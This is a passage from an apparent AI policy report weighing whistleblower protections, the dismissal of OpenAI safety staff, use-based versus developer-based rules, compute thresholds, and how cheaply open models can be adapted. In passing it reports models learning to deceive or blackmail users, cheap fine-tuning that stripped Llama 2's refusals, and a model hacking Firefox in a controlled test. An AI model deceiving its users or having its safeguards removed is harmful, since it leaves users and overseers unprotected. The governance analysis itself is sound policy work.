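The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risks among their managers and to give those managers enough resources, but it carries no personal penalties. The safety-framework officer in the federal plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation resembles the first step of the British regime. Unless the final law also let regulators fine or ban that officer, the company would have a contact person but no one who faced serious personal consequences.

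### Employees who report a danger

A named executive can act only on what she knows, and a regulator often learns of a skipped test only if an employee reports it. California's SB 53 therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports a problem. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

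These provisions don't cover contractors, or an engineer outside safety work who notices a problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover both. It would also protect workers who report dangers that don't involve a violation of law. A worker who won a case could get their job back with double back pay.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's general protections against retaliation have applied to such reports. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but she probably can't rely on those protections if her employer fires her, because they depend on EU members' national laws.

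### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits of these laws became clearer around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

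OpenAI's explanation has been firm but short on detail. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. The company didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

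Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They say Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni was working on agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three deny leaking to the press and say former colleagues are afraid to speak.

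The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have broken a written rule that everyone had ignored until then, and OpenAI may have enforced it honestly or because their work had become inconvenient. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the disappearing messages, which might have settled the matter either way, are presumably gone. Korbak says the company gave him its reason verbally, not in writing. Requiring a written reason by law would be a modest step, and it would at least give a court something to test.

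SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is accurate. It protects reports to the government or to a superior, but METR and Redwood are neither. Korbak also describes his contact with METR as an ordinary part of his job, not as a complaint about a danger. Outside evaluators depend on this kind of routine conversation, so lawmakers could close the gap by adding to the list of protected recipients any evaluator the company has invited in.

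Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 about the three researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and whether the company had fired others for raising safety concerns, and they asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Their letter described earlier staff warnings that executives had set aside. Such a letter brings publicity, but OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it.

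### Letters and resignations

Employees can also try to influence a company by acting together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it by July 28. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. That is probably between 5% and 10% of its staff, judging by the company's hiring plans.

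The signers, who included the chief scientists Pachocki and Kaplan, asked the government to act but didn't threaten to withhold any work, so their letter is weak evidence about whether staff would stop a model. Earlier cases offer better evidence. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

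In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and no regulator has ever moved a frontier developer so fast. Employees have real leverage, but they can use it for whatever they want. In this case they used it against the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and many of them owned equity whose value depended on the outcome.

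Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, left Anthropic in September with a public letter that drew more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). Three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate then backed the same bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". By October, the speaker of New York's city council had invited Coxon to a hearing and was urging other AI whistleblowers to testify (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon's resignation drew politicians' attention, but there is no sign that it delayed a model.

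Researchers may have more influence when they choose an employer than when they leave one. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei, who asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Amodei says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The pay figures suggest that companies would listen to a few researchers with very scarce skills. But if those researchers leave over safety, the company keeps its chips and trained models and loses the staff most likely to object next time.

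### Licensing engineers and regulating teams

A licensed profession could give an individual engineer a stronger right to refuse. In the United States, a licensed civil engineer must approve the plans for a bridge, and the builder can't have an unlicensed person sign them instead. The engineer owes a duty to the public and can lose the license for signing an unsafe design. If frontier models needed a similar signature, a tester at Alder could refuse to approve a version she hadn't examined, and any licensed replacement would also risk losing their license by signing.

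Software engineers have shown little interest in licensing. American licensing boards offered a professional exam in software engineering from 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers didn't require the license, so few people had a reason to get one. A legal requirement would change that, but it would not supply the agreed methods that a profession needs. Nobody can calculate whether a model will behave well the way civil engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, so a licensing board would have trouble deciding whether a tester had been negligent or unlucky.

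Boeing also illustrates the risk of relying on employees to check their employer's work. The US aviation regulator lets some company engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. A license gives engineers a reason to resist their employer, but the employer still decides their pay and promotion.

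A safety team is hard to regulate as a whole because it isn't a legal person, so a court can't fine it or take away its license. Its members can also change during a project, and the company can merge it into another team or abolish it. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, less than a year after announcing it. A duty can survive a reorganization if the law attaches it to an office that the company must always fill, as British banks must do with certain senior management posts.

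### Scapegoats, paperwork and silence

The Volkswagen and Boeing cases support the objection that personal liability will fall on junior staff. A law can address most of this objection by applying only to senior managers and requiring regulators to approve them. A company might still appoint someone who has the title but no power. Regulators can check for this before a disaster by asking whether the manager responsible for testing can delay a release without anyone's permission. If not, the person who can delay it should be held responsible instead.

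Another complaint is that frightened managers will spend their time producing records to protect themselves. British banks have made this complaint for years, and in July 2025 the government proposed to halve the burden of the Senior Managers Regime. Some of this paperwork is surely useless. In an AI company, however, a decision to skip a test may leave no trace, so a signed note of who skipped it and why would be useful. A regulator could ask for short records of a few important decisions, such as starting a large training run or approving internal use of a new model.

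The strongest objection is that fear may also make people hide mistakes. If Wang's account is right, she promptly reported opening the wrong email, and OpenAI then cited her access to that inbox as the reason for firing her. A colleague who makes the same mistake will be tempted to say nothing. Similarly, an executive who is liable for what she knows may prefer not to ask, which is why the British test of reasonable steps is better than one that depends on knowledge.

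Aviation has a partial remedy for junior staff. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA program within ten days have generally avoided penalties, and the reports help others avoid the same error. An AI law could similarly protect engineers who report mistakes quickly, while holding a senior manager responsible for what happens to the reports. Protection from the regulator wouldn't have saved Wang's job, so the law would also have to limit what the employer can do. That limit is harder to write, because companies sometimes need to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the theft of a frontier model could itself be a disaster.

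## The case for overseeing uses instead of developers

Rules on releases, companies, chips and managers all apply at or near the developer, before anyone knows what customers will do with a model. Advocates of overseeing uses think this is too early, because a general-purpose model has no fixed level of risk. The same model can correct a student's grammar, screen patients for cancer or help a thief write convincing emails. They argue that the law should deal with the hospital, bank or attacker using the model, since that is where the harm happens.

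Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, used this argument against California's SB 1047 in his newsletter in June 2024. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed the bill, saying it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The motor comparison works best for open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see customers' requests and refuse some of them, which a motor maker can't do.

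Much of the law these advocates want to rely on already exists. An American lender must be able to give a rejected applicant specific reasons. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal could reject without knowing who had built the chatbot or how much compute its training took.

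### Koonin's case against restricting development

People often use "AI regulation" for very different things. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks this vagueness hides an important difference between regulating how AI is used and regulating how it is developed. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he considers rules on the domestic use of AI feasible and already under way, but doubts that any country can restrain the development of more capable models.

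Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but Koonin argues that a data center training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He says countries have broken burdensome agreements on greenhouse gases and expects them to do the same with AI, especially when it offers a military advantage. Limiting AI development would also mean giving up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development, so doctors, farmers and software developers would press governments to lift the limits.

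In the summer of 2026, for example, a few weeks after the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its parameters, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A US order could not recall Kimi K3.

But Koonin overstates how easily a frontier developer could hide. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented chips. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the American threshold. Chip and power suppliers would notice a run that reached the threshold.

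He also warns that a lab could move abroad to escape supervision, whereas a bank needs its charter and access to the central bank. That threat is real but limited, because the lab would still want American customers and Congress could apply the same rules to any company that sells to them.

Koonin would still require American labs to record their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He mainly opposes requiring approval before models are released, and the belief that domestic rules can control development worldwide.

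### What Texas first proposed

In December 2024, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The bill would have applied when an AI system was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision". The decision had to significantly affect a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, something on a list that included jobs, education, loans, insurance, housing, health care, utilities, legal services, parole and voting. A system was a substantial factor only if it was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more heavily than anything else in the decision.

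Suppose Alder, the largest of the invented developers, sells a large Texas bank a product for scoring mortgage applications, and the bank gives the score more weight than any other factor. The bill would require Alder to first give the bank a report on the product's proper uses, known limitations, measured performance and training data.

The bank would have had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, its data, any foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination, and how the bank monitored the system. Both companies would also have needed a policy for managing that risk. The bank would have had to tell applicants that it was using AI, and an applicant harmed by the decision could have appealed and asked for an explanation. If the attorney general found a violation, the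 company would have had 30 days to correct it before facing a fine of $50,000 to $100,000.

If the bank had instead bought Alder's ordinary chatbot and adapted it to score mortgages, the bank would have had both sets of duties, and Alder might have had none. Under the bill, a company that adapted a system for a high-risk purpose became its developer.

Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that critics warned the bill could "stall" American progress in AI. Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which the legislature adopted that June, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert. The final law dropped the impact assessments for businesses and mainly forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

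### The burden on users and the faults they can't see

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of how rules on uses can burden more people than rules on developers is HB 1709. The United States has about 20,000 companies with 500 or more employees. If half of them did business in Texas and each needed five assessments a year, they would write 50,000 annually. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires perhaps ten companies to write a safety framework.

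Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the bill would have covered trivial uses. In their example, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. It might even have needed one for using a chatbot to draft the job description.

These examples overstate the bill's reach. It exempted small businesses, and a chatbot's help with a job description would rarely outweigh everything else in a hiring decision. The social media case is more plausible for a large employer, since the algorithm may be the only thing that determines who sees the advertisement. But the bill also defined a "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, which might have left out job applicants. A company would still have had the burden of consulting a lawyer to find out whether the bill covered it.

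Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers designed many of their tools for AI that does one task (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). A bank can assess a program that only scores mortgages, but it would struggle to assess a chatbot that its staff use for a thousand different purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that senior managers would respond by deciding centrally who may use AI and for what. They cite research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that this would lose much of the economic benefit, which comes from many people experimenting with a new technology.

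Their other objection matters more for frontier models. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will generally have no way to detect the fault, and they may be the victims. A rule about how customers use a model makes little sense when the danger is that the model will blackmail them. HB 1709 required an impact assessment to cover only what the user reasonably knew or could find out, so a bank could have complied while using a model with a hidden fault. A rule on customers' uses also wouldn't address harm inside the developer before there are any customers.

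Legislators also have to foresee which uses will be dangerous. HB 1709's list of consequential decisions didn't include breaking into a hospital's network or designing a virus. Those are already crimes, but the people who commit them won't comply with a requirement to write impact assessments, and the police may never identify them.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule on uses may also change what the developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examines this with a game between two firms. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular market, such as software that summarizes doctors' notes. The developer moves first. Each firm chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the two share the revenue. Before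 they start, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

The arithmetic is simplest when the firms in Laufer and colleagues' model choose only safety. Suppose the product's revenue equals its safety level, the two firms split it evenly, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, a firm that adds *x* gains 0.5*x* in revenue and pays *x*², so its profit is highest when it adds 0.25. When both firms do this, the product's safety level is 0.50 and each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.188.

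Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve. If the developer adds nothing, the downstream firm has to supply all 0.49 itself. It would receive 0.245 and spend about 0.240, so it would make a small profit and stay in the market. The developer would receive 0.245 at no cost, which is better than 0.188, so it stops investing in safety and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

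That loss is trivial, but a lower minimum does more damage. The developer gains by adding nothing whenever half the minimum is more than about 0.188, so any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
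| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on the product alone doubles its safety in this example, so the result is not a general argument against use rules. But the rule leaves the downstream firm with no profit, and a slightly stricter rule or an unexpected cost could drive that firm out of the market if the developer didn't cover the loss. When rules apply to both firms, the product is just as safe and each firm earns a third more than it would without regulation.

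The firms couldn't reach that outcome with an unenforceable promise. Once the developer had added 0.5, the downstream firm would make more money by adding only 0.25, and the developer would be worse off than before. A law lets each firm rely on the other, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety whenever costs rise with the square of investment and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. They also assume that the firms share revenue in a fixed proportion and obey the rule, and that there is only one developer and one downstream firm. Competition might change the result, because a developer that neglected safety could lose customers to a rival. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

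Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that safety is a single quantity that either firm can supply. A medical software company can check summaries for errors, but it probably can't repair a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. If the company can detect the tendency, a strict rule on the product could work well, because the company couldn't sell the software until the developer fixed the model. If nobody downstream can detect it, the product will pass despite the fault.

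HB 1709 would have created both situations. When Alder sold a mortgage product, both Alder and the bank would have had duties. When the bank adapted Alder's chatbot, the duties might all have fallen on the bank, which is the problematic arrangement in the game.

### What rules on use can reach

A rule on use applies no matter who built the model. If a Texas hospital downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it on its own servers, American regulators would have little power over Moonshot, the model's developer, but they could still inspect the hospital. They could also inspect a bank that used a model from Dogwood, the small developer that no automatic trigger for developers covers.

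The user also has information that the developer lacks. Alder can test its mortgage product on sample data, but only the bank knows who applied, whom it rejected and who later repaid. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the product treats that bank's applicants unfairly. A rejected applicant needs someone to reconsider the decision, and the bank is better placed to do that than a developer with no record of her application.

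An overseer can also stop one use without stopping the rest. If the mortgage product proved discriminatory, a regulator could make the bank suspend it while hospitals and schools kept using the same model. The order against Anthropic in June, by contrast, took two models away from every customer.

For the most dangerous uses, the best place for a rule may be a step that the attacker can't avoid. Someone who wants to make a virus may need to order DNA from a commercial supplier, and the supplier can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. The supplier doesn't need to know which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one. Koonin sees this screening as a template for narrow international agreements, though he warns that AI may help people design sequences that screening would miss.

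## Does a frontier model still need a large organization?

Rules on companies, chips and training compute, unlike DNA screening, work only if few organizations can build a frontier model. If 20 people with a modest budget could build one, a regulator might not know they existed.

Someone who thinks small groups can build frontier models may mean that a small group could reach a new level of ability before any large company, that it could match the large companies only months or years later, or that it could adapt a model a large company has already trained. Small groups adapt models all the time, but the first two claims are much more doubtful.

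### Could a basement team get there first?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a small team could build a frontier model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he returns to a scenario that was common in AI safety writing a decade or two ago, in which such a team builds a system that improves itself from "unimpressive" to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. The scenario is nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement" because the system needs very little compute.

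Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) repeats his view that this algorithm differs from large language models and is more powerful. Nobody can write it as a program yet, but he guesses that once a version of it does anything impressive, making it superhuman would take 30 person-years of work or less.

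A rough calculation shows why the compute might be small. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 20 years, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. A thousand H100s could perform them in 18 days. But this leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to find the algorithm, and a team would also need many failed attempts to find it.

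The usual reply is that someone would already have found a far better method, because so much money depends on improving AI. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. That example is weaker than it looks, since nobody was paying engineers millions of dollars a year to improve suitcases. But most of today's well-paid researchers work on language models, so a different approach may have received much less attention than the industry's size suggests.

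Large companies could also copy a small team's discovery, and those with the most chips have usually gained the most from such discoveries. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight chips. Three years later, OpenAI used more than 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-3, which had the same basic design.

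The disagreement therefore depends on how long the first working version would stay weak. Larger companies would probably notice and overtake the team if the system took a year to become dangerous, but they couldn't if it took only a week. Evidence about language models can't settle this because Byrnes is predicting a different kind of system. No trigger now in force would automatically cover his basement team, and lowering the thresholds to 6 × 10^23 would cover a great many ordinary models.

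### When a 10^26 result costs 10^24

Language models are also getting cheaper to train. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, for example, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan, who disclosed this, added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

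The exceptions to "most" may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26. He also suggests that one of the smaller Claude models may have been partly distilled from Mythos, which its own count would leave out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The paper places models and benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is closer to a factor of three each year.

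If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it reaches a tenth of its starting level after 1.29 years (solving 6^*t* = 10) and a hundredth after twice as long. The table starts from December 2026 and assumes that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour throughout.

| Operations needed for the same result | Rental cost of the run | Date at sixfold a year | Date at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $175 million | December 2026 | December 2026 |
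| 10^25 | $17.5 million | March 2028 | January 2029 |
| 10^24 | $1.75 million | Mid-2029 | February 2031 |

CNAS, a Washington think tank, made a similar projection earlier. It projected that the cost of a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. It also expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, even as older capabilities spread quickly.

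These dates are probably too early for a small group. The leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders benefit only after someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them. In addition, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly.

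backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replies that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods have cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Both of his numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound.

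Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute thresholds would stop identifying the most capable models. Gains from pretraining seemed to be running out, so he expected companies to turn to other methods and thought many more of them might reach the frontier. Pretraining has since sped up, judging by the OpenAI data that Cotra and Denain analyzed, but the thresholds are failing anyway, partly because companies now get more capability from each operation.

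The number of models above a threshold can still grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If public estimates of compute are often too high, as Kaplan says they were for Claude, the forecast may be too high too. It also counts models rather than companies, and one company can train dozens of models.

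### Who is only a few months behind?

The lag between open-weight and closed models is a direct test of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first public closed model to match the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

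Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The choice of test affects the result. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for all models because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

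But the organizations a few months behind are large or well funded. Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, reportedly had about 300 employees at the start of 2026, but it had raised well over a billion dollars. Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory, had about 20 employees in early 2025 and had raised $3 billion. Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence show that a frontier developer might not need thousands of staff, but they don't show that it could do without money and chips.

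Better efficiency alone can't explain such short delays. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, the compute needed for a given result falls by only about 37% in 93 days. A company three months behind would still need nearly two thirds of the leader's compute, and a group with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be two and a half years behind.

Some followers may save compute by training on answers from the leaders' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. If followers depend on such answers, anything that slowed the leaders would slow the followers too.

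### One training run and everything around it

DeepSeek's V3 model is usually cited as evidence that a frontier model can be cheap to build. The company reported in December 2024 that training had taken 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Many news stories treated this as the full cost of building the model, although DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

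Developers need those experiments because nobody can calculate the best recipe in advance. A research team tries new data mixtures or network designs on small models, drops most of them, and tests the rest on larger models, because an idea that works at small scale may fail at a larger one. Developers who are catching up can skip some of this work by copying published methods, but a developer trying to reach a new level of ability needs methods that nobody has worked out yet.

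The leading companies use far more compute than any single run requires. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of that capacity had been used for training and performed like actual H100s, it could have completed 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. OpenAI also uses chips to answer customers' requests, and it needs the revenue. Even so, it can try again after many failed runs, while a laboratory that can afford only one 10^26 run cannot repeat it if it fails.

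Likewise, a training run of 10^26 operations at $175 million would be about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Kaplan discloses how little compute most Claude models needed, but in the same post still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Still, a rich company that has never built a frontier model could rent enough chips for a single run. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, when about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days would need 29,000 H100s, or about 0.2% of the world's supply. Renting them may become harder, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total. In Epoch AI's illustration, their combined share could rise from 20% to about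 80% within five years if their compute kept growing a third faster than the total.

### Training across many sites

A group that can't obtain one large cluster might try to combine many small ones. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips have to combine their proposed changes to the model's parameters after every step. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, a full set of changes takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 1.8 hours. The training run had about a million steps, so communication alone would take about 200 years.

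Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. In tests on small models, this worked about as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. The same reduction would cut the 200 years for Llama 3 to about five months, though the method may not work as well at that size.

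The method doesn't reduce the number of chips much. Every site has to hold the whole model, and training a model with 405 billion parameters requires at least 80 H100s just to have enough memory. Prime Intellect, an American startup, used a similar technique in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s in several countries. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on that many chips would take about 70 years.

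Training across many sites is therefore more useful to a rich group that wants to hide than to a poor one. A company with $175 million could spread its run over dozens of ordinary data centers and avoid the huge power demand that would reveal a single site. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better than pretraining because a distant site can spend most of its time generating attempts and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, starting from an open-weight model trained by the Chinese company Alibaba.

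### Adapting a model that others built

A small group that starts from someone else's model can avoid nearly all of the cost. In January 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers took another of Alibaba's open-weight models and trained it on 1,000 worked problems, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $17 at $2.50 an hour. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. But it depended on Alibaba's original training, which would have taken roughly 2.4 million H100-hours, about 350,000 times as much computing as the additional training.

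Adaptation can also remove safeguards. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model to stop refusing harmful requests, on a single chip for less than $200. A user may not need to train anything. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security patches that hadn't yet reached users.

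Duties based on compute rarely apply to people who adapt models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the Stanford team used far less.

This strengthens the case for acting before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because small groups can adapt only what a larger organization has released. If that organization is in another country and won't cooperate, everyone else still has some warning, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Software companies have perhaps six months between the first closed model with a new hacking ability and an open-weight one that anybody can modify, and they can use that time to fix the flaws the closed model finds.

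### Fewer people and more chips

Frontier developers may need fewer people as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI that leads makes more of the important decisions, such as the direction of the research, while one that collaborates leaves them to people. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models under human supervision, so the exact percentage deserves some doubt, though such a large increase is harder to dismiss.

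Outsiders can check little of this. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Faster work in one area doesn't speed up everything else. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Suppose engineering takes up 44 days of a 100-day project. At 1.6 times the speed, it takes 27.5 days, making the whole project 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the engineering instantly, the other work would still take 56 days, so the project would be only 1.8 times as fast. Many of those days might be spent waiting for experiments to finish,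 and adding researchers, human or artificial, can't shorten that wait without more chips.

So far, automation hasn't made the leading companies smaller. Anthropic kept hiring quickly while Claude took over more of the work. People are still needed, partly to check what the AI produces. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI could do the checking too, staff numbers might fall quickly.

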